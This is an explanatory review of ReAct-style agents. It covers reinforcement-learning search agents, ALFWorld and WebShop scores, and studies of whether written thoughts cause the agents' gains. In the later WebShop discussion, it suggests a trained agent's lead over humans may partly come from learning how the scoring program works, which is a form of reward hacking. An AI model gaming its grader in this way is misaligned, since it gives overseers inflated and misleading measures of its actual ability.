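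Fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought worked much less well, and those models soon got worse with further training. Yao and colleagues argue that such examples teach a model to memorise facts, some of them false, which are of little use for a new question, while ReAct runs teach it how to find facts. Act-only also improved far more than the two methods without search, which supports this explanation.

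A program selected the training runs crudely, keeping every run that ended in the right answer, including lucky ones like the *San Marco* run. The models could only imitate what the large PaLM had already done. To go further, a model would need to try its own searches and learn from the results.

### Learning to search by reinforcement

OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning with human feedback for WebGPT in 2021. In 2025, several groups began training search agents with a reward that a program computes from the final answer. The model attempts a question many times, and training makes the choices in high-scoring runs more probable. According to *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), the main attraction was that nobody has to write example thoughts, whereas prompting and supervised training often depend on good demonstrations,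 which are hard to produce in large numbers.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a loop almost the same as ReAct's. The instructions tell the model to reason whenever it receives new information, then either write a search query or answer. After each query, the harness inserts three Wikipedia passages. The reward is 1 if the final answer is an exact match and 0 otherwise, with no separate score for the thoughts or queries.

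The record of a run contains retrieved passages as well as the model's own words, and ordinary training would also teach the model to predict the passages. Jin and colleagues excluded the passages from the training calculation, which raised the average score over seven question-answering tests from 34.3% to 43.1%.

Their best model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, scored 43.3% on HotpotQA. The untrained model scored 9.2% with chain of thought and 29.9% when the harness ran one search and put the results in the prompt. It scored 13.3% with IRCoT, a prompted method that alternates reasoning and search as ReAct does. Alternating therefore did worse than a single search until the model was trained to do it. Models trained without a search engine scored at most 24.2%, so practice at answering questions alone does not explain the result.

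*ReSearch* (2025) trained models in a similar way at about the same time, also without any examples of reasoning steps.

#### Choosing the reward

An all-or-nothing reward can leave a weak model with little to learn from. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, studied this with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters. They used a training method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

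$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

Suppose the reference answer is "director, screenwriter, actor". In a group of five attempts, one answers "director, screenwriter" and the other four are completely wrong. By exact match all five score 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Token F1, a reward based on shared words, gives the partly correct answer 0.8 and the others 0. The partly correct answer then has an advantage of 2 and the others have −0.5 each, so training favors it.

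After equal amounts of training, the exact-match reward gave the worst results of the three rewards in all three repetitions. It averaged 27.1% over seven tests, against 30.5% for token F1 and 30.7% for token F1 with a small minimum reward for a well-formed answer. It did worst even when answers were scored by exact match. Jayadas and colleagues did not record how often all the rewards in a group were equal, so it remains a hypothesis that this explains the result. They also cite an experiment on larger models in which plain token F1 did worse than exact match because the models stopped giving answers.

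Much of the difference came from runs that ended without an answer. On questions needing several searches, this happened in 22.8% of runs by the models trained on exact match, 12.7% for token F1 and 5.0% for the version with a minimum reward. Trained search agents can thus still fail to finish, the problem that led Yao and colleagues to add a step limit.

The best run, with token F1 and a longer training period, raised the average from 9.2% to 35.2% and cut tool calls per question from 6.6 to 3.4. More searching is therefore not always a sign of progress, although Jin and colleagues' larger model learned to search more often as it trained.

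#### Scores in late 2026

A single reward at the end of a run doesn't show which steps were good. If a run contains an excellent search but fails because of a later mistake, simple training discourages both. In *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model restart from intermediate points in its runs and try different continuations. If most continuations after a certain search succeed, the search earns credit even when one of them fails.

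They tested two Qwen3 models in the same ReAct loop before and after this training. Beforehand, both could already reason at length but had not been trained on these search tasks. All scores are exact-match percentages.

| Test | 4B model, before | 4B model, after | 30B model, before | 30B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31.6 | 48.2 | 41.5 | 48.9 |
| BrowseComp | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
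| GAIA | 15.5 | 21.4 | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 13.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 |

On HotpotQA, training nearly eliminated the smaller model's disadvantage. Ordinary GRPO alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 46.9, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in general. Even before training, this model scored higher with ReAct than PaLM did in 2022, although PaLM was 135 times larger. The smaller model also had a better search tool, so the difference is not due to the models alone.

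AISO's 2021 score of 67.5 is still well above these. AISO learned from labelled evidence and copied its answers from passages, which suits both HotpotQA and exact-match scoring. The newer agents write their own queries and answers, and can use the same loop on the open web.

The other three tests in the table do use the open web, and the small models still do poorly on them. Larger commercial systems do much better. *G-ReAct* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, a search agent from 2025, at 51.5% on BrowseComp and 67.4% on GAIA.

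## Results on household text games and web shopping

Yao and colleagues also tested ReAct on longer tasks in the household game ALFWorld and the shopping site WebShop, where thoughts made a much larger difference than on HotpotQA and FEVER. Runs on those two benchmarks are short, and the main difficulty is finding a fact. A household chore can take dozens of actions, so an agent also has to keep track of its progress.

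### ALFWorld

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household tasks from an existing 3D simulator into text games. Each game lists the furniture in a room and sets a task, such as putting a clean lettuce on the dining table. The agent types commands like "go to fridge 1" or "open fridge 1". The game describes the result, or reports that nothing happens if the command fails. The six types of task are placing an object, placing two objects, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it.

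The game has 3,553 training tasks. Yao and colleagues tested on its 134 "unseen" games, set in rooms that do not appear in training. A game can have more than 50 places to look, so it helps to guess where people usually keep things.

The Act-only agent that failed to clean a knife was playing this game. It found the knife at its second stop, but tried to clean it somewhere other than the sink and never recovered from the mistake. With thoughts, PaLM planned to check each likely place in turn and took longer, finding the knife on a countertop at its eleventh stop. On the way it passed six closed cabinets and drawers without opening them, so it would have missed a knife inside one.

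The thoughts became useful once the agent had the knife. It wrote that it should go to the sink next, which kept it from making the Act-only agent's mistake. After cleaning the knife, the agent wrote that the knife had to go on a countertop. It finished the task with 16 commands and five thoughts.

### Scores on ALFWorld

Yao and colleagues ran the whole test six times, each time prompting with a different ordered pair of the three examples for each task type. They also tested a version with "reminder thoughts", which only restated the goal and the current subgoal. BUTLER is the agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained for the game. All figures are success rates in percent.

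| Method | All | Place | Clean | Heat | Cool | Examine | Place two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only, best of six | 45 | 88 | 42 | 74 | 67 | 72 | 41 |
| ReAct, average | 57 | 65 | 39 | 83 | 76 | 55 | 24 |
| ReAct, best of six | 71 | 92 | 58 | 96 | 86 | 78 | 41 |
| Reminder thoughts, average | 48 | 55 | 59 | 60 | 55 | 23 | 24 |
| Reminder thoughts, best of six | 53 | 62 | 68 | 87 | 57 | 39 | 33 |
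| BUTLER | 37 | 46 | 39 | 74 | 100 | 22 | 24 |

ReAct's best-known score on the household text games is 71%, against 45% for Act-only. Each is the highest score from six prompts, all tested on the same games. ReAct's scores ranged from 48% to 71% depending only on which two examples were in the prompt and in what order. Its average of 57% is the fairer figure, because someone with a new task wouldn't know in advance which prompt would do best.

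Yao and colleagues do not list an Act-only average, but they found that ReAct scored 62% higher in relative terms, averaged over the six trials. Given ReAct's average of 57%, this suggests that Act-only averaged roughly 35% (57 / 1.62 ≈ 35) and that adding thoughts raised the score by about 22 points. ReAct's worst trial also beat Act-only's best. GPT-3 outperformed PaLM, scoring 78.4% with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM.

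The best-of-six scores for the separate task types suggest a smaller gap of about 12 points. Weighted by the number of games, they average about 64% for Act-only and 76% for ReAct. Both averages are higher than the overall scores, probably because Yao and colleagues picked the best prompt for each task type separately.

ReAct did not lead on three of the six task types. Act-only tied with it on placing two objects, BUTLER solved every cooling task, and the version with reminder thoughts scored higher on cleaning. Each type has only 17 to 31 games, so BUTLER's 14-point lead on cooling is a difference of three games.

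BUTLER learned over 100,000 practice games by imitating a rule-based expert, which also showed it what to do after its own mistakes. Its overall score of 37% comes from a single agent trained on all six task types, whereas ReAct's prompts always contained examples of the right type. Shridhar and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each type, and these agents' scores average about 52% when weighted by the number of games. ReAct beats them by only about five points on average, but it needed two examples per prompt instead of 100,000 practice games.

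BUTLER could also escape loops by trying a different command when one failed. Without this ability, its score fell from 37% to 22%. ReAct used greedy decoding and had no such fallback.

### Which thoughts help

The reminder thoughts imitate Inner Monologue, the earlier robot system most similar to ReAct. Yao and colleagues argued that the feedback in that system is different from reasoning. They rewrote their examples so that the thoughts only broke down the current goal and named the current subgoal, leaving out whether a subgoal was complete, what should come next and where an object was likely to be. With these examples, the best-of-six score fell from 71% to 53%, and the average from 57% to 48%.

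In the clean-knife game, PaLM with this prompt wrote that it needed to find a clean knife. It picked up the knife, put it on a countertop without washing it, and then repeatedly tried to put it there again. Yao and colleagues suspect that the phrase "clean knife" led the model to treat the knife as already clean.

That transcript is not typical, because cleaning was the only task type where reminder thoughts did better than ReAct, averaging 59% against 39%. They did worst on examining an object under a lamp, with 23% against ReAct's 55%. Those tasks require finding both an object and a lamp, so they may depend more on thoughts about where things are likely to be. When the difficulty is remembering to wash something, a constant reminder might work better than an occasional plan.

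The test also changed how often the model wrote thoughts. ReAct's examples had sparse thoughts, while the reminder examples repeated one after almost every command, which may have encouraged the model to repeat itself. The lower scores therefore can't be attributed to the content of the thoughts alone. In 2024, other researchers questioned whether that content causes ReAct's gains at all.

### WebShop

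*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates a store with 1.18 million real products from Amazon. Shunyu Yao, ReAct's first author, had built this test earlier with a different group. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 instructions, each describing something to buy, and the ReAct experiments used 500 of them. The agent can return to earlier pages to compare products, and the run ends when it buys one.

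A program scores the purchase:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price met}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

"Price met" is 1 if the product is within the budget and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{type}}$ is lower if the agent buys the wrong kind of product. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. These requirements consist of two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. A pair that meets all of them except the colour scores 3/4. Only a score of 1 counts as success, but any product that meets all the requirements earns it.

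| Method | Average score (out of 100) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the instruction, buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6 |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1 |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7 |
| Act-only | 62.3 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 66.6 | 40.0 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6 |

With one example in its prompt, Act-only roughly matched systems trained on 1,012 human shopping runs. Adding thoughts raised the success rate by 9.9 percentage points, about three times the standard error of the difference, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But Yao and colleagues report only one figure per method for this task, so the effect of changing the prompt is unknown.

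One instruction was to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. The Act-only agent bought the first search result, an $85 pack of 100 strawberry banana crisps, and scored 0.125. The ReAct agent wrote a thought comparing three results with the instruction, chose the most promising one, found the right flavour and size on its page, and scored 1.

The ReAct agent's last thought mistakenly named a pack of 6 as the right option, but the agent then correctly selected the pack of 16. The model evidently doesn't always follow its written reasoning.

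The human experts were the best seven of 13 trained workers, so their 59.6% success rate does not represent average shoppers. They looked at more products than the agents did and reworded their searches more often.

### What the games leave out

In ALFWorld, the command "clean knife 1 with sinkbasin 1" always works if the agent has the knife and is at the sink. A robot would have to grip the knife, hold it under the tap and check the result. The game also gives every object a name and a number, so the agent never has to recognise a knife among other cutlery. Nothing in the game moves while the model is writing. WebShop is just as predictable, because the same click or search always produces the same page.

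Shridhar and colleagues ran BUTLER in the 3D simulator to measure some of what the text version leaves out. In this comparison, BUTLER completed 35% of the unseen tasks in text form and 26% in the simulator, even with perfect object detection and the ability to jump straight to any location. When it had to detect objects from images and travel through the room, it completed 10%, though it still had a map of every room. Part of the loss came from physical limits that the text game does not model, such as whether a large pot fits in a microwave.

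### Later scores on both benchmarks

Some researchers first tried to improve on ReAct with better prompting. In Reflexion, a 2023 method, the model writes a note about what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads it during the next one. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for both methods on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Reflexion scored 42.7% on ALFWorld and 28.8% on WebShop, against 31.2% and 19.5% for ReAct. Retrying works in a game that can be restarted but is poorly suited to actions that can't be undone, such as a real purchase.

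Reinforcement learning brought much larger gains. GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task, gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Feng and colleagues added a second comparison, between actions that the agent took from the same state. They call the result GiGPO. An action's total advantage is

$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

where $A^E$ compares whole attempts, $A^S$ compares actions from the same state, and the weight $\omega$ is 1 in their experiments.

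Suppose two attempts on WebShop reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent opens the second product, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first product and buys it successfully. In the second, it clicks "next page" and eventually fails. If success is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, opening the right product is worth 0.9, opening the wrong one 0.729, and clicking "next page" 0. The mean is 0.543, so without further scaling the three values of $A^S$ are about +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54. Training therefore reinforces opening the right product most, but it also reinforces opening the wrong one somewhat, because the agent recovered from that mistake.

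The second comparison requires no extra attempts because states recur so often. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states appeared more than once within a group of attempts, partly because poorly trained agents get stuck in loops. Loops were a common cause of failure in ReAct runs, but here they provide useful training data.

Several groups improved on GiGPO in 2026. *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) combines experience from different tasks. For example, it treats picking up a remote control and picking up a CD as the same kind of action when each is the object its task requires. The method depends on hand-written rules for each environment to decide which actions are equivalent. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts training near the end of successful runs and moves the starting point back as the agent improves.

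The table gives success rates in percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct prompting | 31.2 | 19.5 |
| Reflexion | 42.7 | 28.8 |
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO (Feng and colleagues) | 90.2 | 75.2 |
| BLPO (Chen and colleagues) | 97.1 in familiar rooms, 93.0 in unseen rooms | 79.4 |
| Reverse-to-forward training (Du and colleagues) | 96.1 | 82.6 |

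*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) lists a similar ALFWorld score of 96.3%. The 93.0% score in unseen rooms is the most comparable to the 2022 test, where ReAct averaged 57% with PaLM, a model about 77 times larger.

The conditions have changed since 2022, though, because the newer agents were trained on tasks from the same game and use different prompts. The ALFWorld prompt in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) lists every permitted command at each step, which should prevent many failed commands. It has no worked examples and includes only the most recent actions and observations. It also tells the model to reason before every action, so the agent still follows the ReAct pattern, with dense thoughts.

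Feng and colleagues list GPT-4o at 48.0% on ALFWorld and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.3%, both without training on the game. These models, since replaced by newer ones, are much stronger than GPT-3, which reached 78.4% in 2022 with two examples of the right task type. The lack of worked examples may explain why GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower.

On WebShop, the best trained agent in the table is 23 points ahead of the human experts. Some of that lead may come from the agent learning how the scoring program works. The program checks for product attributes that the shopper can't see, and an agent rewarded for thousands of purchases can learn which products tend to pass.

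## Whether the written thoughts cause the gains

Yao and colleagues credited ReAct's higher scores on ALFWorld to its written thoughts. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) disputed this in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They rewrote the worked examples in the ReAct prompt in a dozen ways and concluded that ReAct works mainly because the examples closely resemble the task, which lets the model copy their pattern.

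Their criticism concerns three separate claims: that writing thoughts helps, that their timing matters, and that their content matters. Later experiments support these claims to different degrees.

### How the examples changed

Verma and colleagues changed only the worked examples. The model still played the game itself and imitated whatever kind of thought the examples contained.

In an original example, the thought "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it" comes just after the agent sees the bottle. To test whether the position of thoughts matters, Verma and colleagues gathered all the thoughts into one block before the first command. There, this thought becomes "Once I find a spraybottle, next I need to take it", without the number because the agent can't know at the start which bottle it will find. A more general version replaces the bottle with "the object".

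One test of whether the content of the thoughts matters replaced every thought with a placebo, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". Another used examples with two commands that fail, such as putting the bottle on the toilet before picking it up. In one version of this test, the full example printed in the paper has no thoughts. In the other, the thoughts only explain the failures ("Nothing happens because I do not have a spraybottle 2").

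One test of the similarity between the examples and the task replaced one or both examples with ones from another task type. An agent that had to heat an apple might see two examples of "put some spraybottle on toilet", which involve no heating.

The table gives success rates in percent. The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games, while GPT-4 and Claude Opus played 60 each because of the cost.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
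|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| The same, without object names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed commands, no thoughts | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed commands, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| One example of another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
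| Both examples of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

All three OpenAI models did better when the thoughts came at the start. Placebo thoughts seriously hurt only Claude Opus. Every model fell below 7% when both examples came from another task type.

### Which differences exceed chance

Sixty games is a small sample. If two prompts have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ over $n$ games each, the standard error of the difference is

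$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error of GPT-4's rise from 23.3% to 43.3% is about 8.4 percentage points, so the rise is 2.4 standard errors. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Change from original ReAct | Difference (points) | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, thoughts at the start | +20.0 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
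| Claude Opus, thoughts at the start | −6.6 | 9.1 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, placebo | +13.3 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus, placebo | −26.6 | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4, both examples of another type | −23.3 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus, both examples of another type | −50.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 |

The collapse with mismatched examples is far too large to be chance. Claude Opus's loss with placebo thoughts is also unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that the content of the thoughts matters. GPT-4's gain from moving the thoughts is borderline. Verma and colleagues made nearly 50 such comparisons, and two or three would exceed two standard errors by chance even if no change had any effect. A test that paired the results game by game might be more sensitive, but the published tables give only averages.

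The same team later published a longer version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), which adds a second set of GPT-4 results. In these, moving the thoughts raised the score from 26.7% to 40.0%, a gain of only 1.6 standard errors. The longer version also lists GPT-3.5 Instruct's original ReAct score as 50.7% instead of 44.7%, which reduces that model's gain from 2.9 standard errors to 1.9. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain of 19 points, or 3.3 standard errors, is the strongest evidence that moving the thoughts can help.

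Bhambri and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals that are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude Opus. The interval for GPT-4's 43.3% result runs from 33.6% to 53.0%, which would be right for 100 games. GPT-4 was tested on 60 games, so the interval should run from about 31% to 56%.

### Why GPT-4 scored so low

GPT-4's 23.3% is hard to reconcile with the 78.4% that Yao reported for GPT-3, a much weaker model, in the same game. In the 2025 results, GPT-4 scored 26.7% with thoughts in the examples and 70.0% with them deleted. This gap is more than five standard errors, so GPT-4 could play the game well, but something about the prompt with thoughts kept it from doing so.

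The format is a likely cause. GPT-3 continues a text, which suits a prompt that ends partway through a transcript. Later chat models are trained to answer a user, and they often add explanations that the game can't parse as commands. With the original prompt, every Claude model scored 0%. Verma and colleagues then told Claude to give one action at a time and always start with the action, after which Claude Opus completed some tasks. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 1%, so they left it out for the OpenAI models. The instruction may also have discouraged Claude from writing thoughts, since they asked only for actions.

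GPT-4o scored zero with every version of the prompt, including the one without thoughts. It put justifications before its commands, and Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write software to remove them because the other models had no such help. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) used a different harness, in which GPT-4o scored 76.1% without thoughts and 85.1% with ReAct. The zero therefore reflects a mismatch between GPT-4o's output and the harness Bhambri and colleagues used.

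Two limits could also have hurt a wordy model. The harness cut off each output at 100 tokens. Yao's game code, which Verma and colleagues reused, counts every thought towards its limit of 49 steps, so an agent that writes a thought before each command has only about half its steps for commands. Neither paper measures how many runs failed for these reasons.

Some of the thoughts were bad. In one printed transcript, the agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. After picking up the pencil, it wrote that the first shelf was empty and that it therefore needed another one. The second shelf held a mug, so it wrote that it should look for an empty shelf, and it never finished the task. When the examples had all their thoughts at the start, the agent completed the same task. Bhambri and colleagues rightly present this as a weakness of ReAct, but an agent failing because of a false thought is also evidence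 that the content of thoughts affects its actions.

They also found that the next command was invalid 40% of the time after GPT-3.5 Instruct wrote a thought, and 80% of the time after GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Without the error rate for commands that did not follow a thought, we can't tell whether the thoughts caused the errors.

Bhambri and colleagues are right that a prompting method is fragile if it breaks when the model changes. But their GPT-4 results mainly show how well one 2022 prompt transfers to newer models. They are weaker evidence about whether reasoning helps an agent whose harness suits it.

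Bhambri and colleagues' WebShop results have a similar problem. Their six models scored between 1% and 8% with almost every prompt, whereas Yao and colleagues reported 40% for PaLM and 35.8% for GPT-3. When nearly every run fails, thoughts have little room to make a difference. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that because they chose instructions at random, the instructions matched the prompt's example less closely. But Yao and colleagues also used a single example for 500 instructions, so a close match probably doesn't explain their higher scores.

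### How much the examples explain

The effect of mismatched examples is the strongest result in the 2024 study, but part of it has a simple explanation. ALFWorld accepts only certain wordings, and the original prompt doesn't list them, so the model has to learn them from the examples. Verma and colleagues gave agents with a heating task two examples of putting an object somewhere, and agents with a cooling task two examples of placing two objects. Neither pair shows the necessary command, such as "heat apple 1 with microwave 1", so even a person who reasoned perfectly would have to guess it.

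Two further tests avoid this objection because the examples contain every command the task needs. When GPT-3.5 Instruct was given examples of placing one object and had to place two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When it was given examples of heating and placing an object but only had to place one, its success rate fell from 18% to 0%. These tests cover one model and at most a few dozen games each, but they suggest that GPT-3.5 Instruct was following the pattern of the whole example and could not easily recombine its parts.

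The test with synonyms is less convincing. Verma and colleagues replaced names in the examples, such as "microwave" with "oven", while the game kept the original names. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. However, the replacement software also changed letters inside other words. In the printed prompt, "open" became "oballpointpen" and "potato" became "saucepanato", so the example shows the agent typing "oballpointpen refrigerator 1". The test therefore mixes harmless synonyms with a broken command.

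A prompt with six examples, one for each task type, did about as well as the original on the three models that could fit it in their context. Someone building a ReAct agent with older models could therefore avoid sorting tasks by type if the prompt includes at least one example of each type.

In the 2022 experiments, Yao and colleagues used the same examples for ReAct and Act-only, but deleted the thoughts for Act-only. A task's similarity to the examples therefore can't explain the difference between the two methods, though it could explain why both worked as well as they did. Matching examples may be necessary for a good score, and thoughts may still improve it.

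The prompts for newer agents often contain no examples to match. The ALFWorld prompt in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), for instance, lists the permitted commands, so the model doesn't need to learn their wording from an example. For agents trained on ALFWorld itself, the question is instead how closely the test tasks resemble the training data. Their high scores are weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of household task.

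### Whether thoughts help, and when

Kim and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on the 134 ALFWorld games. The first was ReAct, and the second was a version without thoughts. The third had the model write one plan at the start and then only commands. The fourth was their own method, ReflAct, which has the model write before every action, as their version of ReAct does, but about something different. The table gives success rates in percent.

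| What the model writes | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.1, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only commands | 76.1 | 43.3 | 21.6 | 53.7 |
| One plan at the start | 85.8 | 59.0 | 30.6 | 81.3 |
| A ReAct thought before each command | 85.1 | 53.0 | 29.1 | 81.3 |
| A reflection before each command (ReflAct) | 93.3 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 83.6 |

ReAct beat the version without thoughts on all four models. Only the 28-point gain on the larger Llama model clearly exceeds chance by itself, but all four models would be unlikely to improve by luck. This supports the claim that thoughts help, which Bhambri and colleagues' comparison with Act-only had left uncertain. In that comparison, two models did better with thoughts and two did worse, and only GPT-4's loss was larger than chance would explain.

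Kim and colleagues' results support the critics' view on the placement of thoughts. A single plan did as well as a thought before every command, or slightly better. A single plan can work in ALFWorld because there are only six kinds of task and nothing in the room changes unless the agent changes it. "Find the apple, heat it, then put it in the bin" stays correct however many cupboards the agent has to open. Verma and colleagues' rewritten thoughts work for the same reason. Such a plan would be much less useful for the Colorado question, where each search depends on the last result.

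The smaller Llama model did benefit from regular thoughts in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. It succeeded in 27.5% of tasks with ReAct and 14.7% with a single plan written at the start, while GPT-4o did about equally well with either. Kim and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble following a plan they wrote many steps earlier.

#### When the situation changes

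Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a task that an agent can't complete from an initial plan alone. The agent has to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. At the start it sees which files are locked. Occasionally a message reports that a file's lock has changed, without giving the new state. If beta.log starts unlocked, one change locks it and a second unlocks it. All the messages stay in the context, so the agent always has enough information to work out which files are locked.

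Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are open models trained to reason but also able to answer directly. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locked files, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning reduced the rate from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%.

Most of the benefit came from reasoning at the moment of action. Deleting all the earlier reasoning from the context made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B's error rate in runs of up to eight turns. In runs of sixteen turns, keeping it reduced the error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

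Old reasoning can also mislead a model. In 75 test cases, an earlier reasoning note correctly stated that a file was unlocked, then a new message reported that the file had been locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 31 times when the note was in its context and 10 times when it wasn't. Fresh reasoning reduced the errors to 21 when the note was present. Mouseli and Moayedi traced the remaining errors to files whose locks had changed more than once. Numbering the messages, which made the changes easier to tell apart, halved the errors.

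Together, these experiments are better evidence about the effect of position than ALFWorld is. Alternating between thoughts and actions has little advantage over one good plan in a static game with familiar tasks, but it matters when new observations change what the agent should do.

#### When thoughts do harm

Some thoughts make an agent perform worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes three such failures in a model that directs search and code tools. In one, the model did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, although it had correctly used the code tool when run without reasoning. In another, it had a strong guess about part of the answer and searched to confirm it. In the third, it decided that it couldn't access an online document and gave up before searching.

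The effect can also depend on the kind of action. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that reasoning before each action improved perception and planning in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, but significantly lowered their success on precise actions such as alignment and navigation.

This is a reason to have agents write thoughts only at some steps. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes a way to train a model to choose, at each turn, whether to reason before it acts.

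### Whether the content matters

With ReflAct, the model still writes before every command, but it writes something different. In Kim and colleagues' examples, an agent using ReAct typically writes that it has found a spray bottle and should take it. With ReflAct, it writes where it is, what it has found, and that this brings it closer to putting the bottle on the toilet. With the smaller Llama model, this change raised the success rate from 29.1% to 60.5%.

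Stating facts alone was not enough. The same model scored 20.9% when it wrote only the goal before each command, and 29.9% when it wrote both its situation and the goal. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that reminder thoughts did worse than ReAct. The reflections seem to help because they connect the situation to the goal. They do not help every model equally, and the larger Llama model gained only about two points.

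Kim and colleagues also measured how thoughts affect the choice of command. They used entropy, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one command and high when it spreads the probability over many:

$$H = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid c)$ is the probability of command $a$ in context $c$. For the smaller Llama model, the average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. With natural logarithms, this is like going from 3.4 equally likely commands to 1.3. A thought therefore narrows the choice sharply, whether or not the thought is correct. When Kim and colleagues inserted false thoughts into a game about heating an apple, the wrong commands became more likely. Some games that had succeeded without thoughts also failed with ReAct.

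Mouseli and Moayedi ran a more direct version of the placebo test. They stopped runs partway through and inserted different text just before the next command, whereas Verma and colleagues had changed the thoughts in the examples and let the model write its own. The table gives the percentage of attempted moves and deletions that involved a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
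|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 40 |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 47 | 40 |
| Reasoning from a different run | 82 | 40 |
| A correct table of which files are locked | 32 | 16 |
| The model's own reasoning | 6 | 4 |

Each figure comes from only 25 to 128 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is too large to be chance. Writing dots in place of reasoning did not help, so the benefit did not come from the extra length. Wei and colleagues had already found that dots did not help on math problems.

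The correct table contained everything the model needed to know about the locks, but it helped much less than the model's own reasoning. The model had the right facts and still chose the wrong command, like the Act-only agent that held the knife but never went to the sink. The reasoning apparently helps the model both work out the current situation and connect it to what the rules allow.

Mouseli and Moayedi then swapped reasoning between pairs of runs that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 runs. When they inserted the reasoning from the matching run where the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of them. After the same swap, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 runs. In these cases, the inserted text evidently influenced the model more than the record of what had happened.

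These results make it hard to argue that the content of thoughts generally doesn't matter. Verma and colleagues' ALFWorld measurements could still be right, since a model that sees two near-identical games in its prompt may need little reasoning to complete a third, so a placebo would do little harm. In the file task, the agent can't copy a lock's current state from anywhere, so it has to work it out. However, Mouseli and Moayedi's task is small, and both of their models come from the same developer.

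### Whether thoughts reveal the reasons for an action

Yao and colleagues claimed that a person can read an agent's thoughts to understand why it acted. The swapped reasoning partly supports this by showing that the written text can strongly influence the next command. Someone who reads that the agent plans to move beta.log has good reason to expect it to do so.

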